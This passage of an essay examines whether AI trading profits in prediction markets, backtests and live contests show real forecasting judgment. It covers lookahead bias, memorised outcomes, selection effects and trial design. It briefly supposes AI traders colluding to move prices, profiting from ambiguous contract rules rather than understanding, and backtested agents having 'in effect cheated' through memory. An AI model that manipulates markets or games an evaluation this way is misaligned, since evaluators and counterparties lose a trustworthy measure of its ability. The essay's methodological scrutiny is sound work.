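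Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts that made $8.2 million during these suspicious periods and broke even the rest of the time. They selected the accounts by their profits, so some may have been lucky. The stronger evidence comes from August 2026, when Polymarket began to settle the contracts by an average price over 60 seconds, which makes a last-second push on the price much less effective. The signs of manipulation largely disappeared. A group of 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in suspicious periods during the 79 days before the change made only $8,000 in the 79 days after.

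Fund managers may also inflate the value of what they already own. Franzoni, Landier and colleagues (2011) found that the shares most heavily held by hedge funds rose by an unusual 0.30% on the last day of the month and fell back by 0.25% the next day. Much of the rise came in the last minutes of trading, just before the funds recorded their monthly results.

A paper portfolio prevents this kind of manipulation, since imaginary orders don't move prices. With real money, the evaluator can value the AI's holdings at prices averaged over several days and check whether it also traded the asset that decides its bets. These checks become harder if several AIs influence a price together, as trading algorithms that learn to collude might. A trader can also influence events outside the market. Astral Codex Ten mentions people who threatened journalists to suppress news that would have lost them money,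 but describes such cases as rare.

### Reading the rules

The rules of a prediction contract don't always match the question in its title. Suppose a contract is titled "Will the minister resign by 30 June?", but under its rules a resignation counts only once the official gazette has published it. If the minister resigns on 29 June and the next gazette is due on 2 July, the contract will pay nothing. Traders who read only the news might still pay 90 cents for it, and a trader who has read the rules can take the other side for 10 cents.

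Alexander considers the exploitation of such gaps a more serious problem than threats to journalists. Careful reading is a skill, and useful to a lawyer, but here it isn't evidence that the AI understood the minister's situation. The evaluator could ask the AI for the probability that the minister will resign by 30 June and the probability that the contract will pay. If the two differ greatly on the trades that made the most money, the profit came mainly from reading the rules closely. Alternatively, reviewers could remove ambiguous contracts before the trial begins.

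### Checking thousands of neglected prices

An AI can also make money honestly, from public information, by doing more work than anyone else. Alexander met the founder of a start-up whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Luck is very unlikely to explain a 57,000-fold gain. When Alexander asked whether the AI could do it again and reach $200 billion, the founder said no, because Kalshi had only so much easy money, the AI had already taken it, and other people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest.

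Grinold's law shows why a record of sustained profit is hard to interpret. Suppose a human expert makes 100 independent even-money bets a year and wins 60% of them. That is a skill of 0.2 per bet and an information ratio of 0.2 × √100, or 2. An AI that makes 10,000 such bets and wins 51% has a skill of only 0.02, but its information ratio is also 2 (0.02 × √10,000). The two records are equally strong evidence against luck, but on any single question, the expert's opinion adds much more information to the price than the AI's does.

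The average profit per bet doesn't settle the matter either, because neglected prices can be badly wrong. If only three people have traded a contract, anyone who spends an afternoon on it might find an error of 20 percentage points. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* compared statistical election models with Kalshi's prices and found a possible example. No model made money on the presidential contests, which had attracted more than $200 million. The only clear success was in the House of Representatives races, where the contracts were six days old and had attracted less than a thousandth of the money traded on Kalshi's election contracts. The sample of House races was too small to rule out that Kalshi's prices were unusually inaccurate that week, but the result is what we would expect if prices are less accurate when few people have a reason to correct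 them.

Breadth is arguably a superhuman ability in itself. When Alexander asked one AI forecaster about the chance of halving the rate of common colds by 2040, it cited 212 sources and answered in five minutes, for $8. Alexander estimates that a team of expert human forecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. No human organisation could give that much attention to 10,000 questions a week. For an insurer with thousands of policies to price, an AI with ordinary judgment that can study every policy might be worth more than a brilliant expert who can study only a few. Reading more can also improve individual answers, because a forecaster who has read 212 sources may notice something that a more talented one who has read ten will miss.

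The profit test was meant to identify judgment that experts can't check. If an expert could have reached the AI's answer in an afternoon, experts can check its work and the test is unnecessary. If the AI and three bankers disagree about a merger, we can't use the AI's thousands of successful bets on neglected contracts to decide whom to believe, because the bankers might also have beaten those prices if they had had the time. Profits from breadth should therefore count for little when we decide whether to trust an AI over the experts.

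An evaluator could measure the depth of the AI's judgment separately by taking a random sample of its bets before the outcomes are known and asking experts to forecast the same questions. The experts would get the same documents and several hours for each question, but wouldn't see the price or the AI's forecast. If their forecasts were as accurate as the AI's, its profit probably came from diligence. If the AI's forecasts were clearly more accurate, it had understood something the experts missed.

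Such a comparison would take a lot of expert time if the difference were small. As with market prices, detecting a four-point advantage over the experts would require roughly 950 independent questions, and detecting a ten-point advantage would require about 150. At three hours per question, 950 questions would take one expert about a year and a half of working time.

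## Can the test be run on past prices?

Proving that an AI trades well can take longer than the AI stays in use. A backtest avoids the wait, because an AI can trade through twenty years of recorded prices in a few days.

A backtest can also be repeated. Next year's model can trade the same days as this year's, which is impossible in a live trial. The evaluator can run one model several times, or remove its access to news, and see what changes.

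Information about the future can leak into a language model's backtest in two ways. The backtest may supply news earlier than it was available at the time, and the model's training data may include reports of the outcome.

### News that arrives too early

American share trading normally ends at 4 pm in New York. If a company reports good results at 4:05, many databases file the headline and that day's closing price under the same date. A backtest that matches news to prices by date then lets the AI read the results and buy at the 4 pm price, which traders set before the results came out.

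Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the effect with a simple rule without AI. The rule buys a share for one day after a headline reports better results than expected or a raised outlook, and bets against it after the opposite news. On data from 2026, with headlines matched by date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) a trade, about eight times the normal reward for holding shares for a day. When Wang held back each headline until the minute it was published and traded at the next opening price, the same rule lost 6.7 basis points a trade.

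All the apparent profit came from 178 headlines that appeared after the market closed. Trades on those headlines earned an average of 103 basis points when the headlines were matched to prices by date, but lost an average of 8.3 basis points when timed properly.

Wang also built a check for such leaks. It takes a recorded run, replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, and tests whether the information given to the AI up to that day stays the same. To test the check, Wang planted four kinds of leak in each of twelve runs. The check missed three of the four kinds in every 2026 run when the days were chosen at fixed points in each period, because the AI traded only every fifth day and the chosen days fell in between. When Wang moved the check to the days on which the AI traded, it caught all 48 leaks. A developer's assurance that a backtest passed a leak check is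 therefore weak evidence unless we know which days the check covered.

### What the model remembers

Correct timestamps don't stop a model from remembering what happened. On 28 July 2020, the photography company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by roughly 318% the next day. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama-3.3-70B only Kodak's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020. They asked whether the share price had gone up or down, and allowed the model to answer that it didn't know. It put the probability of "up" at about 0.9999. If this model is given the Kodak headline in a backtest and decides to buy, we can't tell whether it understood the news or remembered the result.

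Gao and colleagues use this question to test for memory in other forecasts. Let L be the total probability that the model gives to "up" and "down" when it sees only the name and date, and let M be its forecast from the headline. They estimate:

return = a + bM + cL + d(M × L) + error

If the forecasts rely only on reasoning, they should work about as well on days the model doesn't remember as on days it does, and d should be close to zero. A positive d means they work better when the model is confident in its recall of the outcome. When L was one standard deviation higher, the link between the model's forecasts and next-day returns was about a third stronger.

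L fell almost to zero for dates after the model's training data ended in December 2023, which is good evidence that L measures memory. After that date, d also stopped being significant, but this is weaker evidence because the test can hardly detect an effect when L is close to zero everywhere. Heavily reported days may also be easier to forecast for reasons other than memory, such as clearer news.

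Models can remember a lot of market history. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4o recalled closing levels of the S&P 500 from its training period, sometimes almost perfectly. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading systems, all based on GPT-4o, in two half-year periods when the market rose by nearly the same amount. The first was in 2021, which the training data covered, and the second was in late 2024, which it didn't. The systems' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second period.

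Memory probably explains part of that drop. But six months is a short record, and all five systems used the same model in the same market, so it may just have been a bad period for all of them.

### Hiding names and dates

One remedy is to disguise the companies. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave AI traders prices and trading volumes for large Chinese companies, with no news or accounts. When one model could see the ticker symbols, it described a share as a "defensive blue-chip" and decided to buy more, although nothing in the data showed what the company did. When the researchers hid the tickers but kept the numbers the same, the model declined to trade in all 25 trials.

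They then asked ten models to identify 200 disguised combinations of share and date. The best model included the right company among five guesses 10.2% of the time. No model found both the company and the approximate date more than 1.5% of the time.

News is harder to disguise than prices. If a headline describes an unusual product, a model may recognise the company even without its name. A model may also recognise the period from market movements, since few falls look like that of early 2020, when American shares lost a third of their value in 23 trading days. *MemTrial* (2026) tested whether hiding dates is enough to prevent this when an AI divides money among asset classes. With the dates hidden, GPT-4.1 mini beat an equal split by 0.13 percentage points a month before its training data ended and trailed it by 0.10 points afterwards. With the dates visible, both figures were 0.08. Some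 of the change may reflect different market conditions, but hiding the dates clearly didn't remove the model's advantage in the earlier period.

Developers can also train a model only on text written before the test begins. Gao and colleagues mention a 2026 project that did this with a model of 4 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). That solves the memory problem, but the leading models are far larger, so backtesting the small model would provide little evidence about their judgment.

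### Ninety-one runs through three markets

Wang's benchmark combines most of these precautions. It covers the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market from January to November 2026. The AI starts with $100,000 and decides after every fifth trading day which of 56 large American companies to hold. It can own up to ten at once and can't bet on falling prices. It sees each headline only after the minute it was published, and its orders go through at the next opening price, with trading costs. Wang ran each period both with real names and "blind", with companies and dates disguised. The main study has 91 runs of six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

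| Period | S&P 500 fund | All 56 shares held equally | Range of the six models' average blind returns | Simple trend-following rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +17.2% | +40.1% | +0.9% to +25.4% | +67.4% |
| 2022 | −18.6% | −12.4% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −5.9% |
| 2026 | +12.1% | +11.4% | −0.6% to +8.1% | +19.0% |

Every model beat the S&P 500 fund in 2022, by at least 10 percentage points on average. The returns alone don't show that the models foresaw the fall, because the AI traders held only 44% of their money in shares that year, and a portfolio that is half cash loses about half as much in a falling market.

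The 2020 results have a different problem. Wang chose companies that are large today, which built hindsight into the backtest before any AI made a decision. Anyone who held all 56 equally would have beaten the S&P 500 fund by 23 points.

To separate these effects from skill, Wang estimated each run's exposure to four factors: the whole market, small companies, growth shares and recent winners. No run had a significant alpha. In the median run, exposures accounted for 78% of the return. Wang calculated this share from the sizes of the parts, ignoring their signs. If a run gained 6 points from the market, lost 1 from growth shares and had an alpha of −2, the exposures would make up 7 of the 9 points, or 78%.

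A single run is too short to detect most real skill. Its alpha typically has a standard error of about 7.2% a year, so only an alpha above roughly 14% would be significant by Wang's standard. The average alpha over all 91 runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so these models as a group are unlikely to have had an alpha of several per cent in these periods.

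Repeating a run also showed how much the results depend on chance. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed (the number that sets the random choices in a run) ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026 the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart. Averaging many runs removes much of this variation, but not the luck of the year. If the kinds of shares a model prefers do well in 2026, all its runs will benefit. Ten runs through one year therefore give much less information about skill than one run through each of ten years.

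Wang also compared each of the AI traders' 9,101 purchases and sales with the same decision applied to a random company from the same sector on the same day. This test doesn't depend on a model of risk, and the random companies come from the same list of 56, so the bias from choosing the list with hindsight largely cancels out. A trader with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and the AI traders ranked at the 54th. Seven runs ranked in the top 5% and six in the bottom 5%.

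Reading the news didn't seem to help either. The five models that traded regularly tended to buy companies with positive headlines, but those headlines were almost uncorrelated with returns over the following week. When Wang reran two of the models without headlines, their returns changed by an average of −0.3 points (95% interval −3.4 to 2.7). If an AI earns about as much without the evidence it is supposed to judge, its profit doesn't show much about how well it judges that evidence.

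Some of the models remembered the test periods. Without giving it any data, Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 is a perfect ordering. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which is not clearly different from zero. Yet real names didn't improve the model's forecasts. Across the models, runs with real names returned 1.3 points more on average than matching blind runs, but they also held more of the market. A more capable model, or one with different instructions, might make better use of what it remembers.

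These results don't rule out that AI can beat the market. Wang tested small and mid-size models, not the most capable ones, and they answered once per decision without tools such as web search. Weekly decisions and a limit of ten shares restrict the number of independent bets. The shares of the 56 companies are among the most closely followed in the world, so there is probably less left to discover about them than about shares of small companies. The three Claude models were run with only one seed per period.

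### Longer tests and cleaner tests

A longer backtest gives a more precise estimate but covers more years that the model has read about. For *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built FINSABER, a system that tests AI traders on data from 2004 to 2024. They chose two published traders, FinMem and FinAgent, whose original tests lasted about six months and covered five or six companies. FinMem's creators had reported a 62% gain on Tesla shares over one such period. When Li, Kim and colleagues repeated the test, FinMem gained 5% with one OpenAI model and 20% with another.

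They then drew companies from the S&P 500 as it stood at each date, including some that later disappeared from the stock market. Holding the shares did significantly better than either AI trader, and neither trader had a significant alpha. FinAgent's alpha reached 6.6% a year when it traded shares that had recently done well, but the p-value was 0.35, so luck could easily explain the result.

The models behind both traders had probably been trained on text about much of this period. Li, Kim and colleagues argue that any such leak would have favoured the AI, so it doesn't weaken their negative result. That is reasonable unless incomplete recall led to bad trades. A backtest on years covered by the training data can therefore give us a reason to doubt an AI's skill, but a high return would be weak evidence of skill because it could have come from memory.

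The cleanest backtest uses only prices from after the model's training data ends. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on trading shares in 20 large American companies, using prices from March to June 2025. Eight earned more than an equal investment in all 20, although the abstract describes most models as struggling to beat that baseline. The largest lead was 2.1 percentage points, and the benchmark left out trading costs.

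The test lasted 82 trading days. If a model's lead over the baseline has a volatility of 8% a year, luck alone will typically move it by about 4.6 points in that time, more than twice the largest lead. Chen and colleagues also found that all the models did worse than the baseline in a falling market and better in a rising one. A difference in market exposure would explain this at least as well as skill would.

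Each new model also shortens the clean period, because its training data runs closer to the present. If a developer tries many versions on the same few months, the best result again needs a correction for the number of attempts.

### Twenty years of JPMorgan's AI agents

In July 2026, JPMorgan released a backtest of eight AI agents that moved money between shares and bonds. 中财网's *摩根大通AI代理回测跑赢60/40组合* (2026) reports that the agents used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to sort market conditions into four types, based on growth and inflation. Over twenty years, the best agent beat a standard portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds by 0.7 percentage points a year, with lower volatility. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) reports that all eight beat both that portfolio and the bank's own rules-based system. The bank's strategists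 warned against taking this as proof that AI can consistently outperform markets. Shaw (2026), in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried*, adds that the researchers couldn't rule out that the agents had in effect cheated.

An agent could have built up most of this lead just by remembering that 2008 was a terrible year for shares. A lead of 0.7 points a year compounds to about 14% over twenty years. American shares lost about 37% in 2008, while bonds gained about 5%, so an agent that held 40% in shares that year, instead of 60%, would have finished it about 10% ahead of the standard portfolio. Hiding company names doesn't prevent this, because the agent only has to recognise the financial crisis. The success of all eight agents adds less support than it seems to, since they traded the same history and may have shared the same memories.

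### A modern method in an old market

Researchers at Stanford and Boston College largely avoided the memory problem by building an "AI analyst", a statistical model that learned from market data and so didn't begin with a language model's knowledge of later events. They first trained it on data from 1980 to 1990, using 170 variables from public sources (Walsh, 2025, *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*). It then adjusted the portfolios of about 3,300 American mutual funds once a quarter from 1990 to 2020, keeping each fund's risk and number of shares roughly the same.

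The funds' managers had earned an average alpha of $2.8 million a quarter. The AI analyst added $17.1 million to that and improved on the results of 93% of the managers. The researchers found this so surprising that they spent a year looking for mistakes.

The result is good evidence that most managers missed profits available from public information, but much weaker evidence that the same method would make money now. Investors in 1995 set prices using the computers and statistical methods of the time, and the AI analyst traded against them with methods from decades later. Today it would face rivals with similar tools. One of the researchers, Suzie Noh, told Walsh that much of its advantage would disappear if every investor used it.

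The AI analyst relied mostly on simple variables such as company size and trading volume. Ed deHaan, another of the researchers, thinks the managers missed these profits because turning public data into good predictions was expensive. That fits Grossman and Stiglitz's argument that trading profits pay for research. An investment firm in 1995 would have had to hire many specialists, while the AI in the backtest traded at 1995 prices with cheap 2020s computing. Part of the measured profit is therefore what a firm would have had to spend on research at the time.

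The researchers may also have introduced hindsight, even if the model was never given future prices. They chose its variables and methods after decades of published research on what had predicted share prices.

The comparison with the managers is also unequal because they didn't have the AI's tools, so beating 93% of them doesn't show better judgment. A fairer historical test would limit the AI to the methods and computing power available at each date, but that would exclude the modern systems we want to test. An evaluator has to test a modern AI at the prices traders are setting now to find out whether it has an edge over them.

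## What have live trials of AI traders found?

Companies and university groups have run many live trials of AI traders since 2025, with very different results. In one trial, the shares an AI rated highest gained about 50% in nine months. In another, eight leading models together lost about a third of their money in two weeks.

### When the AI only picks the shares

The two most favourable results come from trials in which an AI judged companies and a fixed rule turned its opinions into trades.

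In Chen and Pu's trial, a leading American chatbot each day scored the companies in the Russell 1000, an index that covers about 93% of the value of the American stock market. The researchers told the chatbot to answer as an expert portfolio manager and to rate each share against all American shares since 1900. They then simulated buying shares in the 20 highest-scoring companies at the opening price, with more money in the larger companies, and holding them until the next morning.

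Between April 2025 and January 2026 the portfolio gained about 50%, compared with 26% for the index. After subtracting the returns explained by its exposure to the market and five known investment styles, Chen and Pu report an alpha of 18.4 basis points (0.184%) a day, with a t-statistic of 2.46. A trader with no skill would do that well about one time in 140. The portfolio replaced 57% of its companies on an average day, but the gap between buying and selling prices was about 1.6 basis points, so trading costs would have reduced the profit only slightly.

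The paper is a preliminary draft, and its tables don't match its text. One table shows an alpha of 0.334% a day, with a t-statistic of 2.96, over 158 trading days. The average daily return in that table would compound to a gain of more than 75%, not the 50% in the text, so the two sets of figures probably come from different versions of the data.

Both versions may overstate the alpha, because their estimates of the portfolio's exposure to the market, 0.30 to 0.35, seem too low. The low estimates may come from a mismatch in timing. The portfolio's returns run from one morning to the next, while the standard factor returns, which the paper appears to use, run from one afternoon to the next, so the regression would miss part of the link between them. This could also explain why the hundred top-rated and hundred bottom-rated companies both have exposures of about 0.4, although the companies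 in an index must have an average exposure to it of about 1. A timing mismatch seems more likely than Chen and Pu's explanation, that the AI favours defensive shares, because its most frequent picks were Broadcom, Nvidia and Microsoft, and the first two usually swing more than the market.

If the portfolio's true exposure was 1, about half of the 0.184% came from the market's rise. With the same standard error, the t-statistic would fall to about 1.2. Matching the times correctly would also remove some noise, so the correct t-statistic could be higher than that, but the published one is unreliable.

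The portfolio also held 20 companies but fewer than 20 independent bets. Broadcom was in it on 63% of days, Nvidia on 61% and Microsoft on 54%. The largest company in the index was worth up to $5 trillion, about 330 times as much as the median one, so weighting by size can put most of the money into a few companies. Ten of the twenty companies with the highest average scores supply data centres with chips, equipment, building work or power, and none of the six factors measures exposure to a boom in data centres. Someone who bought these companies in April 2025 just because they were enthusiastic about AI would probably have beaten the index too.

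The AI's other ratings showed no clear skill. The lowest-rated companies did about as well as their factor exposures predicted. Across nearly 156,000 daily ratings, the correlation between a company's score and its next return was 0.00. Chen and Pu suggest that good news is clear online, whereas companies disguise bad news and amateur investors encourage one another to buy falling shares. That may be right, but it would be more convincing if they had predicted the result. Or perhaps the AI simply gave high ratings to famous, fast-growing companies and these had a good year.

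Chen and Pu could have reported many other portfolios. The AI scored each company over six periods, from one day to a year. With four portfolio sizes, two ways of weighting and three kinds of bet (on the best companies, against the worst, or both), that gives 144 possibilities, and each answer contained dozens of other numbers that could have served as a signal. They could also have worded the prompt differently, and even the same prompt can produce different portfolios. When Chen and Pu repeated the questions some 350 times for each of 30 companies, the average scores had a correlation of only 0.63 with the single answers used in the trial.

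The portfolios overlap heavily, so they gave fewer than 144 separate chances to get lucky. The one-day and one-week scores, for example, have a correlation of 0.97. Chen and Pu also published many of the alternatives, and the top-20 portfolios had a positive alpha over all four periods they tested. They had little choice of start date, since they began when the chatbot first offered live search.

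The company FutureSearch had its AI make forecasts once, on 5 August 2025, rather than daily. The AI predicted the revenue, profit margins and payments to shareholders of every company in the S&P 500 through 2035. The paper portfolio based on these forecasts held the most undervalued company in each industry and short positions in the more overvalued half, for a total of 51 purchases and 231 shorts. FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* gives a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 and an annualised alpha of 21% as of May 2026. Over nine months, a ratio of 3.1 corresponds to a t-statistic of about 2.7.

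By 10 August 2026, the ratio had fallen to 1.45, slightly below the index's 1.51, and the alpha to 10.9%, according to FutureSearch's results page. The portfolio's volatility was 14.5% and its market exposure 0.51, which leaves volatility of about 12.8% that the market doesn't explain. After a year, the alpha's t-statistic was only 0.86, which an unskilled trader would reach about one time in five. The earlier alpha of 21% a year amounts to about 16 percentage points over nine months, and 10.9% to about 11 points over a year, so the portfolio lost roughly 5 points of alpha in three months. The figures exclude trading costs, fees for borrowing shares to sell short, and the dividends short sellers must pay.

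FutureSearch could have bought three companies in each industry, bet against only the worst one, or started a month later. An evaluator would need to know whether FutureSearch chose its rule before seeing any returns to interpret even the May figure. FutureSearch does publish its failures, including a paper portfolio on Polymarket that had lost 19.6%.

A year of share prices is also an indirect test of forecasts that run to 2035. It mostly measures whether investors moved towards the AI's opinion, which they might do even if the opinion is wrong. And a profit might come more from diligence than from judgment. FutureSearch itself tentatively found that accuracy came mostly from researching the present, not from reasoning about the future. The company estimates that human experts would have needed at least 1,000 hours to do its $10,000 analysis.

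### When the AI places the trades

Nof1's Alpha Arena gave the models much more control, letting them decide what to buy, when to trade, how much to stake and how much to borrow. In the first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each started with $10,000, traded six cryptocurrencies and could act every three minutes. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231, DeepSeek with $10,489, and the other four with between $4,126 and $5,799. Together, the six lost about 30%.

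On 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money. In *Zero alpha* (2025), Magnus Ross simulated random trading in the same coins, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. About 10% of the random traders did as well as the best model had done by that date. With six independent random traders, the chance of at least one doing that well would be about 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). A week later most of the gains had gone, and Ross found that none of the final results looked better than random trading.

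The simulation doesn't prove that the models had no skill. As the earlier calculations showed, a contest of about two weeks could reliably detect only a very large edge, so an ordinary one would have been hard to distinguish from luck.

Fees explain some of the losses. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*, Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, or 29% of what it lost. Qwen paid $1,654 and would have gained about $3,900 without fees. All six models made money on only 25% to 30% of their trades, but a trader can still profit with a 30% win rate if its average gain is three times its average loss.

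For the second run, Nof1 added two models and moved to American technology shares. ForkLog lists four contests. One gave the models news and a memory, another told them to protect their capital, a third showed them their rivals' results, and the last required heavy borrowing on every trade. Each model started each two-week contest with $10,000. ThinkAdvisor reported in May 2026 that only six of the 32 accounts made a profit and that about a third of all the money was lost. Grok 4.20 performed best, making 158 trades in the contest that showed rivals' results. Qwen made 1,418 trades under the same instructions.

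Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, concluded that language models need a lot of supporting software and data to have even a chance of making money. He told ThinkAdvisor that the models mistime their trades, choose the wrong amounts and trade too often.

A model could make the last two mistakes even with good forecasts. A trader that borrows enough to hold positions worth ten times its capital, and pays a fee of 0.05% of each position, loses 0.5% of its capital to fees on every trade. After 100 trades, fees alone have taken about 39%. In Elm Wealth's newspaper game, Gemini predicted the market's direction correctly more than half the time but lost money because its bets were so large. The balances in Alpha Arena therefore don't show whether the models forecast prices well.

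The currency trial described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) was calmer. Ten models started with $100,000 each in April 2026 and traded for six weeks, mainly in major currencies but also in precious metals and an American share index. Currency trading is a useful test because exchange rates, unlike share prices, have no general tendency to rise, so a trader who does nothing is a reasonable benchmark.

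In a six-week trial run by HKU Business School, Qwen gained 9.9% and DeepSeek lost 15.1%, while GPT-5.4 kept its positions small and roughly broke even. DeepSeek, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000 trades, and the three most profitable models made between 500 and 800. The trial's leader, Jack Jiang, thinks that gaps between models widen when they have to keep adapting to a changing environment. But luck could produce the same gap. If ten unskilled traders each had a volatility of 24% a year, the best and worst would typically finish about 25 percentage points apart after six weeks, as Qwen and DeepSeek did. The school warns against treating the results as a measure of long-term ability.

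### What passive investing would have earned

Two other trials removed borrowing and fees, and their results look much better until one compares them with simply holding the same assets.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models divide a simulated portfolio between cash and shares in 15 large American companies for 50 trading days, ending on 24 October 2025. Every model gained between 1.8% and 6.3%. But the models couldn't bet against shares, so a rising market would have lifted all of them, and the results table doesn't include the return from holding all 15 companies. The best model, GPT-4.1, had a Sharpe ratio of 2.64, which over 50 days gives a t-statistic of only 1.2, even compared with holding cash.

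A short trial can produce a misleading ranking. When shares fell sharply on 10 October, all 21 models lost money. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the least because it had moved more of its portfolio into cash, but it came second from last over the whole trial.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the models responded to new information. They recalculated the returns as if each model had held its positions from several days earlier. If a model is reacting usefully to news, old positions should do worse. On Polymarket, the old positions returned about 2 percentage points less. With shares, positions two days out of date did very slightly better than current ones, so the models evidently didn't earn money there by reacting to fresh news.

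More capable models didn't earn more from trading shares either. The correlation between models' returns and their scores on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes, was 0.05. HKU Business School likewise found that the models best at reasoning weren't the best traders. Neither result rules out that more capable models trade better, because if luck determines most of the ranking in a short trial, the correlation will be close to zero anyway.

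Qian and colleagues did include the return from holding each asset. In August and September 2025, their Agent Market Arena tested four trading-agent designs, each with five language models. Once a day, each agent decided whether to buy, sell or hold Tesla shares, shares in the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ether. A table in their paper shows that the agents did not consistently beat buying and holding, although the paper concludes that they "consistently outperform" that strategy.

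| Asset | Return from holding it | Combinations of agent and model that did better |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +46.9% | 0 of 20 |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | 16 of 20 |
| Bitcoin | +0.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Ether | +18.6% | 5 of 20 |

Only 23 of the 80 results beat holding the asset. Most of those were for BioMarin stock, which fell, so an agent could beat holding it just by not buying. The five successes with Ether all came from one design, HedgeFundAgent, which earned exactly the same return with every language model, so they amount to one success.

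The best result for Tesla was a gain of 40.8%, with a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 compared with 6.00 for holding the shares. That is a small improvement for the best of 20 attempts. Even holding the shares would have passed the usual 5% significance test, since a ratio of 6.00 over two months gives a t-statistic of about 2.4.

### Correcting for selection

Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, followed eleven of the public AI trading contests held by spring 2026. According to ThinkAdvisor, every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. The profitable winners are weak evidence of skill, since a contest with several models will often produce one by luck. The median is more useful because it isn't selected for success, although fees and badly sized bets can lower it too.

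The Bonferroni correction gives a rough estimate of how many independent attempts a best result could have been selected from and still be significant. The estimate is the 5% threshold divided by the result's p-value.

| Result | t-statistic | Attempts it could withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Pu, alpha in the text | 2.46 | about 7 |
| Chen and Pu, alpha in the tables | 2.96 | about 32 |
| FutureSearch, Sharpe ratio in May 2026 | 2.7 | about 14 |
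| FutureSearch, alpha in August 2026 | 0.86 | not significant |
| LiveTradeBench, Sharpe ratio of the best model | 1.2 | not significant |

Eleven contests with several models each amount to more than the seven attempts in the first row. The higher figure from Chen and Pu's tables could hold up under a moderate amount of selection, but not if correcting for market exposure reduces it substantially. The FutureSearch result was no longer significant by August, even without a correction. None of these trials therefore gives firm evidence of an edge. An edge could still exist in any of them, because a correction this strict would also hide most modest skill.

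Chen and Pu's trial is the most promising to follow up. They continue to update the results online, and their rule for choosing the portfolio is now public, so they can't adjust it to fit returns after January 2026 without anyone noticing. If the true information ratio is about 3.1, as the alpha in their text implies, eight months of new returns would have an 80% chance of showing a positive alpha that is significant at the 5% level. The test should use factor returns measured over the same hours as the portfolio's returns.

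Public contests may also leave out the best AI traders. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, said that none of the AI trading bots he tracked had shown a lasting edge. But he expected the first successful ones to stay secret, because trading on an edge pays better than publicity. Moran told ThinkAdvisor that the same agents should do better inside a top hedge fund, with its private research and faster trading.

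Investment funds could provide longer records than contests, but people usually help make the decisions. As of May 2026, large firms tended to keep a human involved when real money was at stake. Doug Clinton's firm, Intelligent Alpha, runs a fund driven by language models, and Clinton compares managing them to managing human analysts. Clinton said that telling a model about its bias can improve its results. If so, some of the fund's profit would come from Clinton's judgment. An auditor can confirm that a fund made money, but attributing the profit to an AI also requires a record of every human instruction and every trade that a person blocked.

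Intelligent Alpha also tests ten models on a narrower task, predicting whether companies' earnings will beat or miss analysts' estimates. ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, the best score so far. But American companies beat estimates more often than they miss them, so always predicting a beat would also score well above 50%.

### Why the results differ so much

Most of the difference between a 50% gain and the loss of a third of the money comes from the rules of the trials. Chen and Pu's portfolio couldn't borrow, and its AI didn't choose how much to stake. In Alpha Arena, one bad decision about borrowing could wipe out the profit from many good forecasts. The models in LiveTradeBench, which had no borrowing or fees, lost nothing in a rising market but showed no clear edge. Wang's backtest, which also ruled out borrowing, found a slightly negative average alpha.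 Neither the huge losses in Alpha Arena nor the lack of such losses elsewhere is therefore good evidence of how well models judge prices.

Chen and Pu's AI could also search the web freely and choose among about 1,000 companies, whereas the first Alpha Arena models saw mainly price data for six coins. If language models have an edge, it is more likely to come from reading about neglected companies than from spotting patterns in recent Bitcoin prices, where they compete with fast specialised programs. But the companies at the top of Chen and Pu's ranking were mostly ones that many people were already reading about, which does not fit that explanation well.

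With some trading agents, it is hard to tell whether a language model contributed anything to the results. Rashid, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, describe their entry in a live contest on Tesla and Bitcoin. Eight specialist AI agents studied news, accounts and other information about Tesla, but Bitcoin was traded by a simple rule that combined three signals, so a profit on Bitcoin would reflect the rule and the people who wrote it.

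A better trial would record a model's forecasts and run two paper portfolios from them. In the first, the model would choose the trades and their sizes. In the second, a rule fixed in advance would place small bets wherever the forecasts differed most from the price. If only the second made money, the model's forecasts would be useful but its trading would be poor. If neither did, better trading software probably wouldn't help. The trial could also run both portfolios for each new model alongside the old ones, because the models tested so far are older than the strongest available in late 2026.

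## Are prediction markets a better test than stock markets?

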